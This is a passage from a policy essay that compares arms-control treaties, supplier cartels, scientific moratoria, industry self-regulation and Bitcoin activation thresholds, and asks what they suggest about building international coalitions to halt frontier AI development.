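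The number of states with land contaminated by antipersonnel mines fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024, but casualties have been rising again. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, according to the Associated Press' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). About half of these casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which has joined the Mine Ban Treaty.

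Harm from mines is mostly additive, so the mine ban treaty could do a lot of good without the great powers. A mine that Italy destroyed can't injure anyone, whatever Russia does. The treaty's effect depended on how much of the world's stockpiles and how many of the armies actually at war it covered, and it covered a far larger share of the stockpiles than of the armies.

### A majority with no warheads

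Unlike the NPT, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons forbids its members to have any nuclear weapons. According to Parke (2026), in *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review*, it now has 101 signatories and parties, slightly more than half of all states. None of them owns any of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads.

At the treaty's first review conference, which ended in December 2026, members pledged to "challenge the dangerous fallacy of nuclear deterrence." They also agreed to help communities harmed by nuclear testing but put off setting up a trust fund, as Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reported. So far no state has given up a warhead because of the treaty. Two members, South Africa and Kazakhstan, once had nuclear weapons on their soil, but both got rid of them more than twenty years before joining.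 The treaty's supporters hope that stigma will eventually weaken the case for keeping the weapons.

A ban on superintelligence that 101 states without frontier developers signed would be in much the same position.

### When great-power opposition helps

Yet the great powers' absence may be one reason these bans spread. In *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, Petrova (2019) uses the Mine Ban Treaty and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions to argue that a new norm can spread because great powers oppose it. Scholars usually assume that norms spread because great powers back them, or in spite of their opposition. In both cases, smaller states wanted to be seen as leaders, and campaigners praised those that stepped forward instead of shaming those that lagged. The norm cascades also began earlier than the usual theory predicts.

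Negotiating a weapons treaty without a great power might work because a medium-sized country gets a great deal of credit for leading a movement Washington opposes, and little for following Washington. Negotiators also don't have to weaken the text to keep a great power in the talks.

Petrova's account is encouraging for a coalition of middle powers. If Canada, Brazil or Norway could win prestige by leading on AI, American hostility might attract signatories rather than deter them. But the account explains how a norm spreads. Canada could get rid of its own landmines without anyone's help, whereas it has no frontier training runs to give up. Prestige could therefore get a coalition past an activation threshold without making it more effective.

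### Five countries leave the Mine Ban Treaty

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty because the military threat from Russia and Belarus had grown. Finland followed in April. Poland's withdrawal, the last of the five, took effect in February 2026, and Global Rift puts the remaining membership at 162. The treaty now covers 26 of NATO's 32 members, down from all but the United States.

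The military case for leaving was weaker than the ministers suggested. In January 2024, Latvia's armed forces advised against leaving, and their commander said far more efficient weapons were available. Estonia's commander told parliament in December 2024 that there was no current need to leave. Finland's prime minister said the country faced no immediate military threat but wanted to be able to prepare. Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed in the treaty.

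All five had condemned Russia's use of mines in Ukraine. Before they left, Finland, Lithuania and Poland indicated they would start producing mines. The Landmine Monitor called the public reaction of other members "relatively muted."

The treaty's exit rules may have encouraged them to leave early. A member can leave with six months' notice, but if it is at war when the notice runs out, it remains bound until the war ends, so waiting for an invasion is too late. Ukraine, which is in that position, declared in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, though the treaty doesn't allow suspension.

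If an AI treaty made it hard to leave during a crisis, its most nervous members could likewise leave before one began. MIRI's draft has this weakness because it requires members to give twelve months' notice and disarm as they withdraw. Finke's four-month notice period would give members less reason to leave early.

The withdrawals also suggest that a ban is weakest among the members closest to a holdout. Antipersonnel mines are a minor weapon, and two of the five armies had said they could do without them, but their governments still left the treaty after many years because they felt threatened by a neighbour. A government that believed its rival was about to build superintelligence would feel far more threatened.

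### A few exporters and many buyers

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven nuclear-exporting countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, responded by meeting privately in London to agree on what they would sell and on what terms. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members.

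The Nuclear Suppliers Group isn't a treaty. It has no minimum number of members required for its rules to take effect, and it restricts buyers that never agreed to those rules. In the 1970s, under heavy American pressure, France cancelled sales of plutonium extraction plants to South Korea and Pakistan. In 1992, after inspectors uncovered a secret nuclear programme in Iraq, the group began requiring most buyers to accept inspections at all their nuclear sites and agreed to control equipment with both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses.

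The deciding factor here was the share of sensitive technology that the exporters controlled, and at first seven countries controlled nearly all of it. This is the closest precedent for a coalition of states that control advanced chips, which have an even more concentrated supply chain.

The group's failures are just as relevant:

- **Theft.** In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from a project in the Netherlands. Pakistan used them to enrich uranium, with parts it bought from European companies.
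- **Resale.** Khan's network later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. None of the three had to buy from a member of the group.
- **Favours.** In 2008 the group exempted India from its inspection rule, at the urging of the United States, which wanted closer relations. India's test was the reason the group existed.

Supplier groups also tend to decide by consensus, so one member can stop them from keeping up with technology. Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has blocked updates to the control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use goods. A chip suppliers' group would need China as a member, and under a consensus rule China could veto new controls as chips changed.

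### What a few successful proliferators imply

About thirty states have explored building nuclear weapons. Of the roughly 25 that are not among the five the NPT allows to have them, five succeeded: Israel, India, Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa, which later dismantled its bombs. The other four fifths or so gave up or failed.

If an AI regime did equally well with ten states able and tempted to build a dangerous system, eight would hold back and two would go ahead. As in the earlier table of ten developers, the risk of disaster would be about 10% if each holdout had a 5% chance of causing one, but 75% if each had a 50% chance. People who cite the NPT as a success and people who cite it as a warning can agree on its record and differ only about how likely each holdout is to cause a disaster.

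The world has been able to tolerate a few states acquiring nuclear weapons because this doesn't automatically cause a catastrophe. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and other countries can deter a state that has a few. Neither fact would be very reassuring if the danger were an AI system its own developer couldn't control.

Nuclear proliferators were also slow. Pakistan began its weapons programme in 1972 and didn't test until 1998, though it could probably have built a bomb by the mid-1980s. Delaying a determined state by ten years was worthwhile, even if suppliers could do no more than that. Most estimates of how long it would take to catch up in AI are a few years at most. Khan's customers also needed thousands of centrifuges and years of work to use what he sold them, whereas anyone with enough chips can run a copied AI model the same day.

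The NPT also required the least of the states with the most to lose. The United States and the Soviet Union kept their arsenals and gained from stopping others, so they had a strong reason to enforce the rules. A similar AI agreement would let the United States and China continue developing AI while they kept everyone else out. They would probably sign it quickly, but it would not restrain the developers closest to building a dangerous system, and a halt has to stop those developers first.

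## Voluntary agreements among scientists, companies and network operators

The people who build a technology sometimes limit it themselves. They decide what the limit covers and how many of them must accept it, and often nobody outside checks whether they comply. Geneticists, chemical companies and Bitcoin miners have all tried this, with very different results, and AI companies have been trying it since 2023.

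### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from one organism to DNA from another, making recombinant DNA. They usually grew the result in *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Some biologists feared that a modified strain would escape and spread antibiotic resistance, a toxin or cancer.

In July 1974, leading researchers in recombinant DNA asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*). One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The request followed a conference in June 1973, after which participants asked the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards.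 The Academy turned to Paul Berg of Stanford, who had already called off one of his own experiments when colleagues objected to it.

They asked only for caution with a third and much larger type of experiment, which put other animal DNA into bacteria. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, recounts that Berg's group disagreed about how dangerous these experiments were. The moratorium therefore covered only the experiments that everyone in the group would agree to stop. It also had no activation threshold, because the eleven signers committed to stop regardless of what anyone else did.

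Berg and Singer (1995) wrote in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that the moratorium was "universally observed," although many scientists doubted that it was necessary. Berg and Singer had helped to organise the moratorium, and no inspectorate existed to catch secret violations. But a university scientist gains from an experiment mainly by publishing it, which would have exposed the violation. An AI company can profit from a model without telling anyone how it was made.

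#### What the funders added

The moratorium was voluntary, but the scientists depended on people who supported it:

- The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded the vast majority of American recombinant DNA projects. It could withhold money from anyone who broke its later rules, as the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* points out.
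- Britain's Medical Research Council essentially banned the experiments that Berg's group had listed.
- A commercial supplier of the enzymes that cut DNA shipped them with a printed notice. It was supplying them on the understanding that nobody would use them for those experiments.
- European governments set aside about $6,000 to send delegates to the conference that would decide what came next, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*.

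The NIH had no legal power to regulate research, and its rules applied only to its own employees and the people it funded, who made up most of the field in 1974.

#### How it ended

In February 1975, about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They had little data on the risks, and some didn't want to label any experiment hazardous because they feared the moratorium might become permanent. Berg recalled that the debate shifted when somebody suggested ranking experiments by risk and setting precautions accordingly. Participants voted to let most work proceed under containment, which for the riskiest permitted experiments meant airlocks and filtered air. They continued to rule out a few experiments.

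The NIH turned this into guidelines in mid-1976. By then, one official was warning that scientists were "close to mutiny." Work then resumed, nearly two years after the letter. Later experiments suggested that the worst fears were unfounded, and the NIH relaxed the rules.

The scientists had given up relatively little, because the halt was short and narrow and few of them stood to make money from the experiments. But the commercial stakes were already growing. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, notes that Stanford filed for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the moratorium. Herbert Boyer, who had signed the letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco then breached the new rules in the race to clone the insulin gene.

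The NIH also had no authority over companies that took none of its money. The US health secretary dealt with this through the Food and Drug Administration, whose approval companies needed to sell a drug. He had the agency announce that it would approve products made with recombinant DNA only if their developers had followed the guidelines.

In *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, Berg (2004) doubted that the same approach would work for newer controversies, partly because economic self-interest often complicates them. AI has far more money at stake than genetics had in 1974, and its developers answer to investors instead of a public funder. The companies that sell or rent chips to these developers are in the best position to do what the NIH and the enzyme supplier did.

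### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Few Americans distinguished one chemical company from another, so the whole industry's reputation suffered. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade group, responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. All of the association's roughly 180 members had to adopt it, so the programme covered most of the industry's output from the start.

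The programme asked companies to adopt more than a hundred management practices but set no limits on pollution. Each company chose its own targets, assessed its own progress and sent in a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but had not done so by the late 1990s.

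King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* tested whether members became cleaner, using the toxic emissions data that American factories must report to the government. The data covered 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, including three years before the programme began. Members made up about a tenth of the firms but owned roughly a third of the plants.

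King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by how toxic it is. They then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect for a plant of its size in the same line of business. This stopped a large paint factory from looking dirty just because it was large. They found that:

- Members were dirtier than non-members to begin with. Firms that polluted more than others of their kind were likelier to join, as were large firms and firms with well-known names.
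- Members improved their relative performance more slowly than non-members.
- After 1990 the rest of the industry began to improve faster, while members improved no faster than before.

The second result is the least secure. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, membership made no significant difference, but that test was weak because few firms joined or left after 1990. Members might also have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms. King and Lenox were more confident that the programme hadn't helped than that it had done harm. But an estimate that corrects for which firms choose to join suggests that membership raised a plant's toxic pollution by 16% between 1988 and 2001, compared with similar plants outside the programme.

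Most of the industry by volume had joined Responsible Care, and the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the improvement mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency, so these totals alone do not show that the program succeeded.

A firm with a poor record had good reasons to join, because membership could help it reassure customers, neighbours and perhaps a court, and nobody would compare its emissions with its promises. When an agreement is easy to join and nobody checks compliance, the least careful developers may gain the most from signing, contrary to the assumption that the most careful sign first.

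#### The nuclear industry's version

King and Lenox contrasted Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies run to check one another's safety. By one account, the institute greatly reduced the risk of accidents. It inspected its members and twice passed its findings to the government regulator, which carried out its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. The institute also had fewer member companies than Responsible Care, and regulation had reduced competition between them.

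Like the nuclear industry, AI has few leading companies, but AI companies compete fiercely. A trade association also can't easily impose the missing penalties, because antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish one another. King and Lenox concluded that sanctions probably have to come from informed outsiders, such as a regulator or independent certifiers.

By 2002 the chemical industry had replaced its old codes and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. The Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* cites a federal report that credits King and Lenox's research with directly helping to improve the programme.

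### Bitcoin's signalling thresholds

Unlike the geneticists and the chemical companies, the developers of Bitcoin, a digital currency, wrote down what share of participants would be enough. Thousands of computers keep copies of Bitcoin's record of payments. Companies and individuals called miners compete to add the next block of payments to the record. About every ten minutes, one of them wins and earns new coins. A miner's chance of winning is proportional to its computing power.

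Nobody owns Bitcoin's rules; volunteers write new software, and the people who run the network choose whether to install it. If only some miners enforced a new rule, the network could split into two incompatible records. From 2016, developers therefore used a standard procedure in which miners mark their blocks to show that they are ready. If at least 95% of the blocks in a 2,016-block period (about two weeks) carry the mark, the rule takes effect one period later.

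Miners with more computing power produce more blocks, so the threshold is weighted by compute. Any group of miners with slightly more than 5% of the total computing power has a veto.

#### The SegWit stalemate

Bitcoin miners could signal support for SegWit from November 2016. The change moved signatures to a separate part of each block and made room for more payments. Many miners wanted larger blocks instead and withheld their support. For most of the next eight months, well under half of blocks signalled support.

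Two groups then tried to end the deadlock. Some users announced that from 1 August 2017 their computers would reject any block that didn't signal for SegWit, even if that split the network. In May 2017, companies that said they had more than 80% of mining power agreed in New York to activate SegWit and later double the block size.

Developers wrote an interim rule under which, once 80% of the blocks in a period of just 336 blocks had signalled support for it, participating miners would reject every block that did not signal for SegWit. Miners who still refused would earn nothing, so the 80% could force the other 20% to signal, which would satisfy the original 95% rule without changing it. Miners reached the interim threshold in July, and SegWit took effect on 24 August.

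| Change | Threshold | Blocks counted | Mining power needed to block it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegWit, original rule | 95% | 2,016 (two weeks) | just over 5% | Not met for almost nine months |
| SegWit, interim rule | 80% | 336 (56 hours) | just over 20% | Met in July 2017 |
| Taproot | 90% | 2,016 (two weeks) | just over 10% | Met in June 2021, after six weeks |

For Taproot, a later change that improved privacy and allowed more complex payments, developers lowered the threshold to 90% and gave miners only about three months to reach it. If the attempt had failed, everyone would have known quickly and could have tried something else. The short deadline was probably more useful than the lower threshold, because nearly all the large mining groups supported Taproot and it might well have passed at 95% too.

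The SegWit episode suggests that a coalition needing 95% compliance can start penalising the rest at a lower threshold, as long as it can impose an effective penalty.

#### Signalling without complying

Bitcoin miners could signal support for a rule without enforcing it. In July 2015 a stricter rule took effect after 95% of recent blocks had signalled support. Soon afterwards, a small miner that hadn't upgraded produced an invalid block. Roughly half of the network's mining power was adding blocks without fully checking the earlier ones, and several miners extended the invalid block into a chain of six. The rest of the network rejected all six blocks.

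The miners lost their rewards for those blocks, so they learned of their mistake within hours. If an AI company signs a commitment to test its models and doesn't test them properly, years may pass before anyone finds out.

The New York agreement was also only half fulfilled. Its organisers cancelled the larger blocks in November 2017 because too few users supported them. Miners could impose SegWit because it tightened the rules, so computers running the old software still accepted the new blocks. Larger blocks loosened the rules, so those computers would have rejected them no matter how many miners agreed.

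#### Why AI developers can't do the same

A Bitcoin miner's coins are worth something only if other people accept its blocks, so a majority can make a dissenting miner's work worthless by ignoring its blocks. Dissenters can leave, as supporters of larger blocks did in August 2017 when they started a separate currency called Bitcoin Cash. But the new coin was worth far less than Bitcoin, and their departure didn't stop anyone else from using SegWit.

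An AI developer does not need such acceptance. If 80% of developers agree to stop at a certain capability and refuse to recognise anything beyond it, the remaining 20% can still build, run and sell a more capable model, which will be more valuable because the others have stopped.

To get similar power over holdouts, a majority would have to control something the holdouts need, such as chips, cloud computing or access to customers. Checking compliance would also be much slower than verifying a Bitcoin block, which anyone with a computer can do in seconds.

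### What AI companies promised and what they did

AI companies have made four main sets of commitments to governments since 2023. Twelve developers had trained a model above 10<sup>25</sup> operations by mid-2025, and the number of them that joined each set shows how much of the frontier it covered.

| Agreement | Companies that signed | Of the twelve developers | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
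| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 | 6 | Average score of 53% |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 | 9 | 12 had published a safety framework by early 2025 |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | 26, plus xAI for one chapter | 5, including xAI | Commission could impose fines only from August 2026 |
| White House accord, 2026 | 6 | 6 | First deadline is 31 December 2026 |

#### The White House commitments of 2023

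In July 2023, seven companies made eight promises to the Biden White House, including testing models for dangerous capabilities before release, sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights from theft. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched each company's public disclosures for evidence that it had met each one by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

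OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon scored highest, with at least 60% each. These six companies make up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The average across all 16 companies was 53%, so the other ten must have averaged less than 50%. Companies that signed early also tended to score higher than those that signed late, so adding signatories lowered average compliance.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights. The sixteen companies averaged 17% across the three indicators for this commitment, and eleven scored zero. A single failure also matters more here than for any other commitment, because a holdout that steals a leading model catches up immediately.

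These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A zero means that Wang and colleagues did not find enough public evidence, but the companies had promised to publish information for only one of the eight commitments, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences against spies. Some of the eleven companies barely develop models, so they had few weights to protect. A high score does not show that signing changed what a company did, because it may already have been doing what it promised.

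The 2023 commitments had no monitoring mechanism. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, apply to the right companies and be publicly verifiable. For example, each company could report after six months on what it had done.

#### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more joined later. Unlike the White House group, the signatories included companies from China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates.

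The promise to publish a framework was the easiest to check, since it was specific and had a deadline. METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks in early 2025, or 60% of the signatories. Nine of the twelve developers above 10<sup>25</sup> operations (75%) had signed, but only six (50%) had also published a framework. Mistral and Zhipu were among the signatories that had not published one. ByteDance, Huawei and Aramco had not signed.

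Besides publishing a framework, which was the easy part, the companies had agreed to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. Each company sets this limit for itself, so it can comply by setting the limit too high to ever reach. It can also revise the limit later. In 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

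Even a specific promise can lead to disputes. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model several weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring them, and nobody had authority under the commitments to decide who was right.

#### The EU code of practice

When the EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, 26 companies had signed the whole code of practice. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, along with many small companies far from the frontier. xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and no Chinese developer signed.

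The AI Act binds companies whether or not they signed the code, and from August 2026 the European Commission could fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The code is therefore backed by a regulator, unlike Responsible Care.

#### The White House accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta signed after refusing the European code, which suggests that whether a company signs depends on what the agreement requires and who is asking.

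At first the accord had no dates. On 3 December the six companies agreed to a schedule with the administration's AI task force:

- By 31 December, each must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same.
- By 31 January 2027, minimum standards for internal controls are due. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the schedule also includes a January date for board reviews.

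There is no penalty for missing a deadline, according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*.

The accord follows some of Wang and colleagues' advice. It targets a small group of companies, and anyone will be able to count how many have hired an auditor by the end of the year. But that count would show only whether the companies had set up the checks. The useful evidence will be what the auditors find, whether anyone outside the company sees it, and what happens if a company ignores it. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor and keeps the report private, the accord could end up resembling Responsible Care's self-assessments.

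A credible threat of regulation would make this less likely. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the framework legal force. That prospect would give the companies a reason to show that the voluntary version works, and the government would have a framework to enforce if it didn't.

The six signatories include every American developer on the list of twelve except Inflection, and none from any other country. They include only two of the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute, since Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle did not sign. Nvidia may have the most unused influence of the six, because it could affect far more developers by attaching safety conditions to its chip sales, as the enzyme supplier did in 1974, than by auditing its own models.

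## How long coalition-building takes

Six companies signed the White House accord in September 2026 and are due to hire auditors by the end of the year. Governments usually need much longer to bring a binding treaty into force. They have to agree that there is a problem, negotiate a text, and get enough governments to ratify it. Once the treaty is in force, they still have to implement it.

### Agreeing that there is a problem

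This stage is the hardest to measure because it has no official start. Two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, and governments adopted the Montreal Protocol thirteen years later.

Chesterman argues that major changes to global institutions require a crisis. The League of Nations followed the First World War, the United Nations followed the Second, and the IAEA followed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But change can still be slow after a crisis. The IAEA opened in 1957, twelve years after the bombings.

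In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England recognising that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm." Governments have since partly retreated. By 2025, as Chesterman recounts, Britain and the United States had renamed their AI safety institutes, and the follow-up summit had replaced "safety" with "action" in its title. At a UN meeting in July 2026, neither Washington nor Beijing argued for a slowdown. Washington argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while Beijing promoted its cheap open models as a public good, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

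### Negotiating a text

Moser and Rose's *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?* examined 88 regional trade agreements and found that negotiations took longer when more countries took part and when those countries were in different regions. *On the Path to Trade Liberalisation* found that trade agreements with more provisions took longer to negotiate and to ratify. A halt agreed by only the United States and China would have the advantage of few parties, but it would require far more of them than a trade agreement does.

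Economic models of bargaining predict less delay under majority rule than under unanimity, because the other governments can proceed without one that holds out for better terms.

The talks on autonomous weapons may be the most discouraging example for AI. A UN expert called for a moratorium on these weapons in 2013, and governments began discussing them the next year in a forum that works by consensus. A group of government experts has met annually since 2017 but is still debating what counts as an autonomous weapon. Chesterman calls the group's progress "halting, at best." He adds that governments have been least willing to accept commitments, even non-binding ones, when they were most able to deploy such weapons.

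### Ratifying up to the threshold

Diplomats can sign a treaty quickly, but most governments then need approval at home. *Environmental ratification moves* (Mazzega) measured both steps for 51 environmental treaties adopted between 1958 and 2018.

| Interval | Median | Mean | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| From adoption to a state's signature | 35 days | 1.4 years | 49 years |
| From a state's signature to its ratification | 2.7 years | 3.8 years | 40 years |
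| From adoption to a state's ratification | 5.1 years | 8.1 years | 55 years |
| From adoption to entry into force | 4.4 years | 4.7 years | 17 years |

The first three rows are about individual states, and the last is about whole treaties, which usually take effect before most of their eventual members ratify them.

The time states take to ratify a treaty varies widely. Half of the states that ratified the Paris Agreement had done so within 328 days of its adoption. A 1997 convention on sharing international rivers took just over thirteen years to reach the same point.

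Other kinds of treaty have been faster. KEI's *Number of Countries to Enter into Force* lists 17 agreements outside intellectual property with complete dates. Their median time from adoption to entry into force is 1.8 years, once an error in the Mine Ban Treaty's date is corrected. Times range from nine months for the Convention on the Rights of the Child to almost eleven years for the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The list includes many famous agreements, so it probably makes treaties look faster than they are.

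In KEI's list, the number of ratifications required makes little difference to how long agreements took. The median was 1.6 years for the six that needed five or fewer ratifications and 1.8 years for the four that needed 40 or 50. This may be because negotiators set high thresholds mainly for treaties they expect to be popular. A recent example is the High Seas Treaty, which protects marine life outside national waters. Governments adopted it in June 2023, and it reached the 60 ratifications it needed in September 2025, according to AZERTAC's *UN ‘high seas’ treaty clears ratification threshold* (2025). It took effect in January 2026.

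Delays in ratification come mostly from domestic politics. States whose diplomats took part in the negotiations are more likely to sign, but they don't ratify any sooner. Mazzega found that northern and western European states tend to ratify first. The United States and Japan had ratified fewer than half of the 51 treaties, but ratified those fairly quickly. China and Russia had also joined relatively few.

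The median state's delay is therefore a poor guide to how long an AI treaty would take if it needs the United States and China. The US Constitution requires two thirds of the Senate to consent to a treaty, so 34 senators can block one. The Senate might approve a halt within weeks of a disaster, or it might never approve one.

### Reaching real compliance

The last stage can be the longest. The United States needed 26 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect to destroy its stockpile.

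A treaty's entry into force may also change less than its supporters hope. Describing their findings for Democracy Without Borders, researchers who reviewed evaluations of many treaties doubted that future treaties outside trade and finance would be worth the effort without a means of enforcement. The treaties that worked seemed to do so by changing what governments considered normal. Studies of the later legal steps found much smaller effects from ratification and none from entry into force.

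Governments may start to change their behaviour before a treaty is legally binding, which would help if time is short. But a developer stands to lose a great deal by obeying an AI halt, so changing norms would probably not be enough. Inspectors would also have to be at work, and MIRI's schedule allows two years to find the smallest clusters of chips.

### Six months after Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout.

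A week later, the leaders of the G7 called for a treaty that would oblige states to report such accidents. The IAEA's governing board set up a drafting group on 21 May. Experts from about 60 countries met in Vienna for four weeks that summer, and governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September. It took effect on 27 October, six months and a day after the explosion.

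The experts started from guidelines that the IAEA had developed in response to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and published in January 1985. The guidelines covered which events to report and what information to share. Few governments had paid much attention to them, but the drafting group could now turn this voluntary advice into legal duties.

The convention was also easy to accept. A state only had to warn others about an accident that could send dangerous radiation across a border, not close a reactor or admit an inspector, and reporting accidents with nuclear weapons was optional. Only three states had to consent before it took effect, and they could do so by signature alone, so in principle it could have begun without any country that had a reactor.

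Its weakness became clear after monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium in autumn 2017. Scientists traced the cloud to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that there had been an accident, and no government took responsibility.

An agreement to report serious AI incidents could probably move at a similar speed after a disaster, especially if someone had already defined which incidents count. The case is much weaker evidence of how quickly a halt could be agreed, because members would give up far more by halting than by sending a warning.

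### Ten days in Moscow

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 restrained the nuclear powers themselves. American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and agreed on the text by 25 July. Those three states had to ratify the treaty, and it took effect on 10 October, less than three months after the talks opened.

The ten days came after almost five years of negotiations. The three governments had been discussing a ban on all nuclear tests since October 1958 and had stopped testing for much of that time without a treaty. They couldn't agree on inspections, which the Americans thought were necessary to tell underground tests apart from earthquakes. By early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering two or three inspections a year, and the United States wanted at least seven.

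The United States and Britain had already proposed a solution in August 1962, a second, narrower treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. States could detect the banned tests from outside one another's territory, so the treaty needed no inspections. The Soviet Union rejected it. The Cuban missile crisis frightened both sides that October, and in July 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted a partial ban. The negotiators in Moscow worked largely from the 1962 draft.

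The negotiators of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty reached agreement quickly by leaving out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify, and testing moved underground. More than two thirds of all nuclear tests took place after the treaty, most of them underground. France and China refused to join. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow the arms race.

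Negotiators on AI could make a similar trade by limiting training runs in large data centres, which inspectors can find, and leaving out research on algorithms, which would require far more intrusive checks. Companies would then have a strong reason to put their effort into algorithms, which would weaken the limit.

### The AI coalitions so far

Governments have drawn up two notable AI treaties. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, wrote one to protect human rights and democracy. The other would establish the World AI Cooperation Organization.

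| | Council of Europe convention | World AI Cooperation Organization |
|---|---|---|
| First official step | Feasibility work, about 2019 | Chinese proposal, July 2025 |
| Opened for signature | 5 September 2024 | 16 July 2026 |
| Signatories | 21 by October 2026 | 38 by November 2026 |
| Ratifications | 1 (European Union, May 2026) | 1 (China, November 2026) |

Each has exactly one ratification, although neither would limit how capable a model can be.

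#### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe adopted its AI treaty in May 2024, about two years after drafting began and five years after it first explored the idea, according to Mobile World Live's *Nations sign first legally binding AI treaty*. The EU and eleven other non-members, including the United States and Japan, helped draft it.

The Council of Europe's AI convention needs only five signatories to ratify it, at least three of them members of the Council, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. In late October 2026, the Dutch government's record of the convention's status, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, listed only the EU's ratification. Fifteen members had signed,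 but the EU isn't a member, so the convention still needed four more ratifications, including three by members. Even if those four came in December 2026, it couldn't take effect before April 2027, almost three years after its adoption.

The delay is ordinary, since the median state in Mazzega's data took 2.7 years to ratify after signing. The burden of complying is a less likely explanation, because each party can choose how to deal with private companies. Norway will apply the convention's principles to them directly, while Ukraine promised only "other appropriate measures" and the EU will rely mostly on its existing AI Act.

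#### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's organisation went from proposal to signing in a year. AsiaOne reported that no country had publicly joined before the first 29 signed together. Eight more signed on 30 and 31 July, and Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) names Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam among them. Georgia, which had already signed the European convention, also signed.

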